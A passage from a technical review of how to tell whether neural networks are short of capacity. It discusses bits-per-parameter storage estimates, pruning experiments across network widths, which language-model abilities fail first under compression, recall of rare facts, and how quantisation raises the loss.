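
The constant should therefore be measured with the same kind of data, network and training as the load. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, for example, Song and Ye (2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers.

After 1,000 exposures, the smaller network would probably miss some facts. Near-complete recall was reliable only up to 1.8 bits per parameter, which for this dataset means at least 3.2 million parameters. The larger network should learn everything. If it didn't, a shortage of bits would be unlikely, and we should first suspect the training, as with the junk data and the collapsing ternary networks.

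For synthetic data like these, a load near or above one is good evidence that the network is limited by the number of bits it can store. A larger network given the same number of exposures should then recall more. Such a load does not prove that the architecture can store no more, or show how the network arranges the facts it has stored.

### Why natural text has no agreed load

The constants of 2 and 3.64 bits per parameter imply that GPT-2 Small can store roughly 250 to 450 million bits, which is the denominator of the load. Nobody knows the numerator, which is the number of bits its training text requires a network to store.

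Regularities in text need far fewer bits than random facts. There are a million sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 999. If the answers were random numbers between 0 and 1,998, storing them would take about 11 million bits, but a short rule for addition produces all the correct answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) separates such compressible skills from facts that a network has to store one by one, and estimates the size of released models from how many obscure facts they know. Ordinary text mixes the two, and even the facts are partly predictable. For example, a university's founding year is easier to guess if you know roughly when similar universities were founded.

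How much a network has to store also depends on whether it learns the regularities in its data, which depends partly on how it is trained. Basareh and colleagues built datasets in which some facts follow from others. In one of them, a third of the facts were combinations of two others, as when a mother's parent is a grandparent. When the researchers tuned the training settings thoroughly, networks memorised such data at a smaller width than random facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured data needed the same width as random data.

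Morris and colleagues handle real text by comparing the trained network with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. Only the bits that the network saves beyond the reference count as memorised. This measurement works, but its result depends on the reference. They used two references, a network of the same size trained on all the data and a larger, better one. As the dataset grows, the memorised amount rises, then falls when the network replaces details of individual texts with general patterns. This amount therefore cannot serve as a fixed requirement.

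Estimates for real knowledge are correspondingly far apart. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that those sources contain about 20 billion words, which would imply less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, but they did not measure this figure. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising Wikidata, a database of facts, would take a network with about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues object that the networks behind that estimate had not trained long enough to reach their capacity.

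## How much of a trained network can be pruned away

Researchers can prune any trained network, even if they don't know how much information its training data contain. They set weights to zero until performance drops, and the share of weights left suggests how many parameters the network was using. Capacity in this test therefore means the number of parameters.

### The procedure

A basic pruning experiment has four steps:

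1. Train the network and record its accuracy or loss on examples held out from training.
2. Rank the weights by importance, most often by magnitude, meaning their size regardless of sign.
3. Set the lowest-ranked few per cent to zero and measure performance again.
4. Repeat the removal until performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The share of weights left at that point is the network's effective density. It depends on how the weights are ranked, and ranking by magnitude is crude, because a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large input. A better ranking might find a smaller set of weights that works equally well, so effective density is an upper bound on the share of weights the network needs.

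Experimenters can also retrain the remaining weights after each removal. Suppose a neuron passes its output on through a weight of 1. Ten copies of the neuron, each with an outgoing weight of 0.1, compute the same function. Removing nine of the copies cuts the signal to a tenth, so pruning without retraining does serious damage. Retraining can raise the last copy's outgoing weight to 1, which restores the original function.

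Pruning a network without retraining it measures how many weights its current solution is spread over. Retraining the network after pruning tests whether a smaller solution exists. If the retrained network performs poorly, there may still be a smaller solution that the retraining, or the ranking used to choose which weights to remove, failed to find.

### Wider networks keep more weights

*The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network uses more weights for the same task simply because it has more. The paper uses "core" to mean the weights left after pruning. If the task alone determined the core's size, the core would be the same size at every width, and effective density would fall steeply as networks got wider.

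Schoots and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The default network had two hidden layers, with 300 and 100 neurons, and the others had 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times as many. They trained every network until its loss reached 0.2, so all performed about equally well before pruning. They then repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy on held-out images had dropped by 5%. They ran the experiment with 10 random initialisations and 5 random splits of the training data. Multiplying the number of weights by the average effective density gives the approximate size of the core.

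| Width | Weights | Effective density | Density if the core were fixed | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% | 17,000 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% | 64,000 |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% | 231,000 |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% | 622,000 |

The widest networks kept 32.2% of their weights after pruning. If this remaining core were the same size at every width, they would have kept only 6.0%. Their core had more weights than an entire unpruned network of twice the default width. Yet the narrowest networks reached the same loss with fewer than 24,000 weights. A wide network could copy any of their solutions by setting its extra weights to zero, but training did not lead the wide networks to solutions that small. A large core is therefore weak evidence that a task needs many weights.

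Pruning could remove about 30% of the weights even from the narrowest networks. At 2 bits per weight, their 23,920 weights hold about 48,000 bits, while random labels for the 55,000 training images would carry about 183,000 bits. The networks therefore could not have memorised the labels and must have relied on regularities in the images, yet they still had weights to spare. This is partly because the tolerance allowed a five-point drop in accuracy, which nearly doubles the number of mistakes for a network with 94% accuracy.

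Schoots and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, with two convolutional architectures. Convolutional networks slide small groups of weights, called filters, across the image. In one architecture, a residual network, effective density stayed between 53% and 55% at every width from 0.1 to 2 times the default. In the other, effective density depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. At twice the default width, these networks kept 36.4% of their weights after training with Adam and 29.5% with Adagrad. Schoots and colleagues also point out that earlier pruning results for OPT, a family of language models, fit the same pattern between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

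It is not clear why the core grows. One possible reason is that weights that start small stay small, which would leave a similar share to prune at every width. To test this, Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training. By chance, 16% of all weights would be in both groups. They report more overlap than chance in every layer of the convolutional networks trained with Adam, so the starting weights may explain part of the result there. They found less overlap than chance in the first two layers of the wider fully connected networks, so this explanation probably doesn't hold for them.

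Wide networks may also compute something different from narrow ones. The widest fully connected networks tended to make more similar mistakes than the narrowest ones did, but the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern. A third possibility is that wide networks have separate neurons for features that share neurons in narrow networks. If so, the growing core would reflect a shortage of dimensions in the narrow networks after all. Schoots and colleagues did not test this directly.

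### Tasks of known size

Nobody knows how many neurons are needed to recognise digits. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* by using a teacher network with random weights to generate the task. The teacher had 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and student networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce its outputs. A student with 10 hidden neurons is large enough to represent the teacher's solution exactly, so any more are unnecessary.

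Matveev and colleagues measured how many weights they could prune from each student without retraining. They also wanted a measure that would stay accurate when a solution is spread over many weights, as in the example of the ten copied neurons. In that example, only the sum of the ten outgoing weights affects the output. Changing all ten together changes the output, but moving some weight from one copy to another does not, so only one of the ten independent directions of change has any effect.

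Their measure, the behavioural recovery rank, counts the directions that matter in a whole network. For a trained network with weights θ*, they define the behavioural loss of other weights θ as

L(θ) = average over inputs x of ½‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

where f_θ(x) is the network's output. This is zero at θ* and grows as the outputs change. Its second derivatives at θ* form a matrix called the behavioural Hessian, whose eigenvectors are directions in the space of all weights. Those with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step changes the outputs most. The next step is to rebuild the network from the k most important directions alone:

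θ_k = θ_ref + Π_k(θ* − θ_ref)

Here θ_ref is a reference point (zero in the teacher experiments), and Π_k keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those k directions. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network performs within a chosen tolerance.

When students were narrower than the teacher, each added neuron brought 21 parameters and raised the rank by an average of 10.8 directions. Once students were at least as wide as the teacher, each added neuron raised it by only 1.7. Matveev and colleagues had placed this change of slope at the teacher's width. When they estimated its position from the data instead, they got 9.5 neurons, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3. The rank's growth therefore slowed at approximately the width where extra capacity stopped being useful.

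Matveev and colleagues tried magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates the harm from removing each weight, and removing whole neurons one at a time. With all three methods, the number of parameters kept continued to grow as students became wider than the teacher. When they recalculated the best output weights after each removal, the curve flattened for whole-neuron removal but kept rising for the other two methods. We would expect this flattening if the wider students spread the teacher's computation over more neurons, because the remaining neurons could then compensate for those removed.

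The rank also has weaknesses. Under strict tolerances it no longer flattens, because many directions with small individual effects start to count. It can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights can change the rank without changing any output.

On MNIST, the rank and the network's accuracy give conflicting answers. Matveev and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of equal width, once per width:

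| Width of each hidden layer | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26,506 | 55,050 | 85,642 | 118,282 | 152,970 |
| Test accuracy | 95.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

The rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters across the whole range. Matveev and colleagues describe this as consistent with a capacity-limited regime, in the sense that extra width adds directions that affect the outputs. But accuracy hardly changed from a width of 96 onwards, so by the usual performance-based definition, the wider networks show little sign of being short of capacity. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, and the loss may still have been falling.

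The definition based on performance is the better guide, since a network can use more directions without performing better. The MNIST ranks also provide little evidence about the last few points of accuracy. The computation covered only the 12,000 most important directions, so the highest accuracy for which Matveev and colleagues report a rank is 92%, close to what a classifier with no hidden layers achieves. But the ranks suggest that the growing cores of Schoots and colleagues are not just a result of counting individual weights, since a count of directions also grows with width on the same dataset.

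### Pruning with retraining

Retraining usually allows much heavier pruning. In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) studied residual networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights across the whole network, reset the rest to their values from early in training, trained to the end again, and repeated the cycle.

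As the density falls, the error of such a network at first stays close to that of the unpruned network. It then rises as a power law, so each halving of the density multiplies the error by the same factor. Finally, it levels off at a high value.

In the middle stage, density can be traded against width and depth. Networks have the same error if they have the same value of

l^φ · w^ψ · d

where l is the depth, w the width relative to a default, d the density, and φ and ψ are constants fitted to the architecture and task. A wide, sparse network can therefore match a narrow, dense one. With five fitted constants in total, a formula built on this rule predicted the errors of 4,301 pruned CIFAR-10 networks. On average its predictions were off by less than 2%, with a standard deviation below 6%. Repeating the same experiment with different random seeds already produced a standard deviation of 3.4%.

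The formula also predicts that the smallest pruned network with a given error comes from starting with a larger, more accurate network and pruning it until its error rises to that level. Stopping as soon as the error begins to rise always leaves more weights than necessary. Starting with too large a network also leaves more weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width and the lower density does not fully offset this. The real networks showed the same pattern. So even with retraining, the number of weights left depends on the starting network as well as on the task.

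### Other causes of easy and hard pruning

Two networks with the same architecture and data can differ in how well they prune because they were trained differently. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning*, trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for between 10 and 160 epochs (passes through the data), pruned it to between 5% and 80% of its weights, and retrained it. Finishing training before pruning, which is the usual advice, worked best when 14% or more of the weights were kept. When 10% or less were kept, the pruned networks had a lower error if the original training had stopped early. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, also helped when 10% or less were kept and hurt when 14% or more were.

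Zhou and colleagues relate this reversal to the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the weights. They retrained two copies of each pruned network with different random noise, then measured the training error along the straight line between the two copies' weights. In the first of their three regimes, the error rises along this line, so a barrier separates the two solutions. More noise or less training before pruning tends to remove the barrier, which leads to the second regime, where the copies still give rather different outputs. In the third regime, there is no barrier and the outputs are similar. Lightly pruned networks reach this regime through longer, less noisy training.

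This makes it hard to compare how well networks of different widths can be pruned. A fixed number of epochs may suit one width better than another, and the training settings that look best can change with the target density. Training to the same loss, as Schoots and colleagues did, can still take a different number of steps at each width. A comparison is more convincing if its result holds across several training lengths and batch sizes.

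A pruning rule can also break a network by cutting off one small layer. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the weights in each layer of a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks, and retrained the rest for eight epochs. The network's macro-F1, an average over all types of a score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.542 to 0.271.

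The network had too few connections to its input. Its first layer had only 192 weights before pruning. Pruning left 38 of them, and nearly half of the layer's 64 filters no longer received any input. When Biswas left those 192 weights alone and pruned the other layers as before, the score was 0.529. It was 0.527 when he ranked all weights together and removed 80% of the total, which left 136 weights in the first layer. A fully connected network lost only 0.013 with 5,145 weights left, fewer than the 5,823 left in the damaged convolutional network. But when Biswas cut the fully connected network's input layer to 38 weights too, its score fell by 0.323.

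Most of the damage could be repaired without restoring any weights. The network's normalisation layers rescale signals using averages recorded during training, and a few of these averages were wrong after pruning and retraining. Recomputing them from unlabelled training data raised the score from 0.271 to 0.502, so the pruned network had enough weights to do much better than its initial score.

The same problem may have affected the narrowest networks of Schoots and colleagues, who also removed an equal share of the weights in every layer. Those networks had hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, with 23,520 weights in the first layer but only 300 in the second and 100 in the last. Damage to the small layers could explain part of their high effective density. Nobody has checked this, but pruning one layer at a time would be an easy way to test it.

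Pruning can also improve a network, which makes it harder to detect damage from test performance. Jin, Carbin and colleagues examined two reasons for this in *Pruning’s Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022), one of which is additional training, because their pruning method retrained the network after every removal. They put VGG-16, an image classifier, through the same schedule on CIFAR-10 without removing any weights. Its test error matched that of the pruned networks until those had only about 1% of their weights left. A fair comparison therefore needs an unpruned network with the same additional training. Rosenfeld and colleagues' method should be less affected, because it returns the weights to their early values before each round.

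The other reason is that removing weights acts as regularisation: it limits how closely the network fits individual training examples. Jin and colleagues gave some of the training images random wrong labels. With 15%, 30% and 60% wrong labels, pruning VGG-16 to the best density improved its test performance by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6%. The pruned networks fitted the wrong labels less closely, and training narrower networks had a similar effect. Pruning can remove useful capacity and harmful memorisation at the same time, so the test score may stay the same because the two effects cancel out. Measuring the loss on correctly labelled training examples separately helps to distinguish these effects.

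### What easy and hard pruning support

If researchers can remove most of a network's weights without retraining it and lose almost no performance, the network had more parameters than it needed to compute its function. This counts against the claim that it had too few parameters to compute that function in a different way. Retraining makes the evidence less direct because the network may compute the function differently afterwards, so researchers would have to check whether the structure they want to explain is still there.

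A network could lose 80% of its weights and still have too few dimensions for its features, because removing individual weights leaves the layers as wide as before. Removing whole neurons tests more directly whether an MLP has more neurons than it needs, but in a transformer this doesn't change the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

A network that is easy to prune might still do better if it were larger. Rosenfeld and colleagues included only networks up to the size at which adding width or depth began to increase the test error, so most of these networks were probably limited by capacity. Their error still stayed nearly flat during the first rounds of pruning. A network can have weights it does not need for what it has learned and still need more weights to learn more. Pruning can also make a language model lose many rarely used facts without changing its average score.

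If a network is hard to prune without retraining, that is weak evidence that it lacks capacity. The widest networks of Schoots and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of weights for a task that far smaller networks had learned equally well, and Matveev and colleagues saw the same in student networks with more neurons than their task required. Pruning can look even harder when it damages some layers more than others, and some networks that tolerate little pruning perform just as well after their weights are rounded.

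The evidence is stronger if little can be pruned even with retraining, under several training settings and with small layers protected. The network then probably has few weights to spare, at least for any solution that training can reach from its current one. Only a larger network that does better would show that this one is also too small for its task.

Balogh found switch-like neurons in GPT-2 Small, and the most informative way to study them by pruning would be to remove other neurons from the same MLP layers. If many of those could be removed with little damage while the switches kept working as before, it would be hard to argue that each layer's 3,072 neurons were too few for a smoother computation. Balogh's own explanation, that the 768-entry residual stream is crowded, would still be possible.

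## Which abilities fail first in smaller models

The average loss weights each kind of prediction by how often it comes up. Suppose one token in 200 completes a rare fact, and a smaller model does 2 bits worse on each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by only 0.01 bits per token, the same as if every prediction had got 0.01 bits worse. The model may have too few parameters for rare facts but plenty for grammar, so researchers have to measure each ability separately to find out which ones are limited by capacity.

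### Images that pruned networks label differently

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined whether pruning image classifiers reduces accuracy more on some classes than on others. They trained 30 unpruned networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and another 30 at each of four pruning levels, gradually removing small weights during training. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

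They also flagged individual test images for which the label that the 30 unpruned networks gave most often differed from the label that the 30 pruned networks gave most often. This comparison doesn't use the true label, so the pruned networks may still classify a flagged image correctly.

| Change to the weights | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
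| 30% removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Some of these counts are probably noise. At the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. When the networks are almost evenly split on an image, its most common label can also change from one set of 30 trained networks to another. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it produced 58 affected classes and 2,019 flagged images. The counts at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of damage, but those at 70% and 90% are far above this noise level.

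The flagged images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones were flagged. Of the flagged images, 44% required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the flagged images had a wrong or inadequate label, and 59% showed several objects, so a different prediction for these images is not necessarily worse.

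### Recalling facts and using the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared language models' ability to recall facts from training with their ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, using a method that adjusts the remaining weights without retraining the model. The table shows how many weights they could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of its original value.

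| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Weights | 30% |
| Web search questions | Weights | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting text | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| Search questions with a supporting text | Prompt or weights | 60% |
| Questions with a text that contradicts the real answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Learning a classification rule from 32 examples | Prompt | 60–70% |

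The contradictory texts give the clearest comparison, because a model cannot have stored a made-up answer during training. The classification results are harder to compare. On a two-option task, where guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 80% to 76% is within the 5% tolerance but has lost 4 of its 30 points above guessing, or 13%. Accuracy on the questions about texts does not have this problem, and it still holds up under much heavier pruning than recall does.

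Jin and colleagues then compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced recall by more than 5%, whereas answering from a supporting text stayed within 5% down to 6.7 billion. The 13-billion model is 57% smaller than the next larger model, so this comparison cannot show where recall starts to decline, although the paper's abstract gives the same 30% threshold for smaller models as for pruning.

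Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing independent facts takes parameters in proportion to the number of facts, while a small set of weights can handle many kinds of learning from the prompt. They did not test this. In one of their experiments, pruning 60% of the MLP weights hurt recall more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. This may not mean that facts are mostly in the MLPs, because LLaMA has about twice as many weights in its MLPs as in its attention layers, so pruning the same percentage removes about twice as many weights.

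### Newer models and conflicting rankings

More recent work confirms that rare facts are fragile, but not that recall as a whole fails first. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including pruning, quantisation and random noise. They tested 16 tasks with short answers. For each task, they measured accuracy above chance as a share of its undamaged value, c, and fitted

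c = exp(−n·h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. If one task keeps 80% of its score, a task with twice the fragility keeps 64%.

Tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the type of damage. The median correlation was 0.90 between different kinds of random damage and 0.875 between random damage and compression of the same model. Recall of well-known countries' capitals survived longest, while arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add. Capitals that appeared less often with their country in a large public text collection tended to fail earlier (median rank correlation 0.42). Frequency made almost no difference for codes the model only had to look up in the prompt (0.08).

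Passages that a model has memorised word for word can also disappear early. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads made models reproduce far fewer training passages, while performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads stayed about the same or improved.

Tasks fail in a similar order under different kinds of damage, which makes it harder to infer a shortage of capacity from early failure. Random noise removes no parameters or dimensions, yet it affects tasks in nearly the same order as pruning. Wang and Bagci could predict much of this order from the undamaged model's margin, which is how far the log-probability of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one. When the margin is small, any kind of disturbance can easily change the answer. A task that fails first under pruning may therefore be one the model had learned only weakly,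 rather than one that needs many parameters. However, noise reduces how many bits the weights can hold reliably, so a shortage of bits could still explain the early failures. The comparison of OPT models avoids this problem because the smaller models were trained at their own size and not damaged afterwards.

Some recent studies reach the opposite conclusion about facts. *UniComp* (2026), which compares pruning, quantisation and distillation, finds that factual recall is the most robust ability, while multi-step reasoning, instruction following and multilingual tasks are more fragile. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tests compressed versions of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models still answered questions about popular people and things most accurately, but under heavier compression, accuracy on these questions often fell proportionally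 more than on questions about obscure ones.

Differences in scoring explain part of the conflict. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings, and nine of them shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. A task was about eight times as fragile when the model had to write the answer twice, separated by a comma, as when it chose from a list. Most of the errors in the written format were answers that broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Jin and colleagues required written answers both in tasks that asked for recall and in tasks that supplied a text, so answer format cannot easily explain the gap between the two.

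Wu and colleagues also grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, not of the answer. In Wang and Bagci's capitals test, the frequency of the capital predicted whether a fact survived compression when the frequency of the country was held constant, but the frequency of the country did not predict survival when that of the capital was held constant. Guessing may also contribute, because a model that has learned nothing about an obscure politician can still get the nationality right by naming a common one, and the compressed model is likely to make the same guess. Wu and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to facts that the original model had learned.

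The order in which abilities fail remains unsettled for tasks that need longer answers. Wang and Bagci found that reasoning, coding and similar tasks did not keep a stable position in the order, and that multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning, which agrees with *UniComp*. A model can also score low on such tasks because it never finishes its answer. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a model whose layers each contain 256 alternative MLPs, called experts, of which only some process any given token. After pruning to 64 experts per layer, the model often repeated the same text until it reached the token limit, so its score doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem.

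### Rare facts in released models

Li's probes test recall across a much wider range of model sizes, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because a model cannot write questions about facts it has not learned. For the harder levels, Li drew 557 questions about facts such as the founding years of museums from the database Wikidata, and 345 from records of computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists ask for a researcher's subfield and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person. Li excluded answers that a model could work out by a rule, and later removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or other defects.

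Li assigned each question a level using six models of increasing size, from 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's level is that of the smallest model that answered it correctly. Li dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly but a larger one missed.

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The fitted line explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. To test it, Li left out one model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size from its accuracy. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, 72% within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The largest errors were much bigger, with estimates of 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and only 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which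 has 109 billion.

Li's selection of questions exaggerates this relationship. Li kept a question only if the larger models in the series answered it correctly whenever the smaller ones did, so accuracy was bound to rise with size in those six models, and probably in others trained on similar text. Leaving out one model at a time does not remove this effect, and close relatives of the omitted model stay in the fit. Leaving out all the models from one company would be a stricter test. The selection does not account for the whole relationship, because size also explained 90% of the variance on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark that Li did not design, though only ten models had published scores.

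A model may have stored a fact even when its answer is wrong or missing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, compared with 15% for the earlier model. Models can also fail to retrieve facts they have stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions correctly when its prompt included related facts than when it included meaningless text of similar length.

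### Too little room or too few exposures

Storing a rare fact can take as many bits as storing a common one, but the network has fewer opportunities to learn it. A network without enough capacity for every fact should lose the rarest ones first, much as the toy model drops the rarest features. A network with spare capacity may still miss those facts because they appeared too seldom in training. We should therefore expect rare facts to fail first whether the network is limited by capacity or by data.

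Li's results contain evidence for both limited capacity and too few exposures in training. Models of the same size released between September 2023 and June 2026 showed no clear improvement over time. Developers have generally trained newer models on more text, so if too few exposures were the main limit, newer models should answer more questions correctly. But the additional text may not include the obscure facts in question. The evidence for too few exposures is that models correctly gave the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. Li estimates that a founding year takes only about 9 bits to store, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the gap. More plausibly, most texts about a famous bridge give its name but few give the year it opened.

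Comparing released models of different sizes cannot show whether the smaller ones lack capacity, because larger models have often trained on more text. The OPT comparison held the amount of text fixed, but larger networks may also learn more from each exposure. Li cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. A small OPT model might therefore have had the capacity to store the missing facts and needed only to see them more often.

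To separate the two limits, experimenters can add invented facts like those in the biography experiments to the training text and control how often each one appears. They then vary the size of the network while holding exposures fixed, and vary exposures while holding size fixed. The biography networks stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures and 2 after 1,000. In round numbers, these rates imply the following shares of two sets of facts:

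| Parameters | Exposures | Stored of 15 million bits | Stored of 30 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 million | 100 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 10-million-parameter network has enough room for the whole smaller set, because it learns every fact after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures it still misses some, while a network twice its size learns them all. It is capacity-limited at that point only in the sense that a larger network does better with the same data. With the larger set, the 10-million-parameter network still lacks a third of the facts after 1,000 exposures. If more exposures and better training settings do not help, but a larger network does, a shortage of room is the better explanation.

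If a network is at capacity, showing it one group of facts more often should also improve its recall of that group and worsen its recall of others, even if it sees the others as often as before. A network with spare capacity should be able to learn both. The extra exposures must not replace other training text, because a loss elsewhere could then come from seeing less of that text.

For natural facts, researchers can approximate this control with families such as Pythia, whose models of different sizes all trained on the same public text. They can count how often the text states each fact, then compare how well models of different sizes recall facts with similar counts, and how well each model recalls facts with different counts. This omits the most informative step, which is to keep training the small model until more exposures no longer help.

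## What sensitivity to low-bit quantisation shows

Post-training quantisation reduces only a network's capacity in bits. If the loss then rises sharply, the weights may already have been storing as much as they could. The loss may also rise because rounding disturbs every weight, and even a network with plenty of spare capacity can be sensitive to small disturbances. To interpret the rise, we first need to know what determines its size.

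### How rounding raises the loss

The simplest form of post-training quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. If the weights span a range r, a b-bit grid has 2^b values spaced Δ = r/(2^b − 1) apart. For weights between −0.5 and 0.5, a 4-bit grid has 16 values with a step of 1/15, or about 0.067, so a weight of 0.21 becomes about 0.233.

Tamamori (2026), in *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions*, derives an approximation for the resulting increase in loss. Let δ be the list of rounding errors, one per weight. For small errors, the change in loss depends on the gradient, which is the slope of the loss along each weight, and on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Training ends near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, so only the curvature term remains:

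L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Each error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the errors spread evenly over this interval, their average square is Δ²/12. If the errors of different weights are also uncorrelated, the terms that mix two weights average out to zero, and only the diagonal entries of H matter. Each diagonal entry is the curvature of the loss along one weight, and their sum is the trace of H. The expected increase in loss is therefore

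½ · (Δ²/12) · tr(H) = Δ² · tr(H) / 24

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, so it roughly quadruples the increase. With a range of 1 and a trace of 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Bits per weight | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss | 0.0006 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.19 | 0.85 |

This network would seem almost unharmed at 6 bits and badly damaged at 3, although the damage grows by nearly the same factor with each bit removed. A collapse that looks sudden therefore does not mark the point where the weights run out of capacity. The approximation also becomes unreliable at low precision, because the errors are no longer small. In the small memory network that Tamamori tested, the drop in a measure of recall was proportional to (Δ²)^0.80, so each bit removed roughly tripled the drop.

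The formula contains the range of the weights and the curvature of the loss, but no term for capacity. If one weight in a group is 5 and the rest lie between −0.5 and 0.5, that weight increases the range from 1 to 5.5 and the expected damage thirtyfold, even though the group does not hold thirty times as much information.

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ widely in their sensitivity to quantisation. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by a weight w, apply a ReLU and multiply the result by a second weight a. If the inputs are positive with an average square of 1, the correct output equals the input, and the loss is half the squared error, then any positive weights with a·w = 1 give zero loss. The curvature is a² along w and w² along a, so the trace is 2 if both weights are 1 and about 16 if w = 4 and a = 1/4. A grid shared by both weights also has to cover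 a range four times as large in the second case. Together, these two differences make the expected increase in loss from quantisation almost 130 times as large.

Giving each weight its own grid removes the difference in this example. The grid for w becomes four times as coarse, but the curvature along w is a sixteenth of what it was, and the reverse holds for a. Practical methods partly do this by using a separate scale for each group of weights, typically 128 per group. GPTQ, a widely used method, also chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's outputs on sample text change as little as possible. Its errors are correlated by design, so the formula does not apply to it exactly.

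Capacity can still matter indirectly. A network that stores more facts in the same number of weights might need each weight to be more exact, and its loss would then have higher curvature. This would need to be tested in trained networks.

### Description length and the local learning coefficient

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) argues from the principle of minimum description length that sensitivity to rounding measures how much information a network's weights contain. Suppose a sender wants to send a dataset to a receiver who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. The sender can send the weights first, then the data in a code based on the network's predictions. More exact weights take more bits to send but reduce the number of bits needed for the data, and the best description has the shortest total length.

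How exact the weights have to be depends on how many nearby settings work almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings around a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. For small ε,

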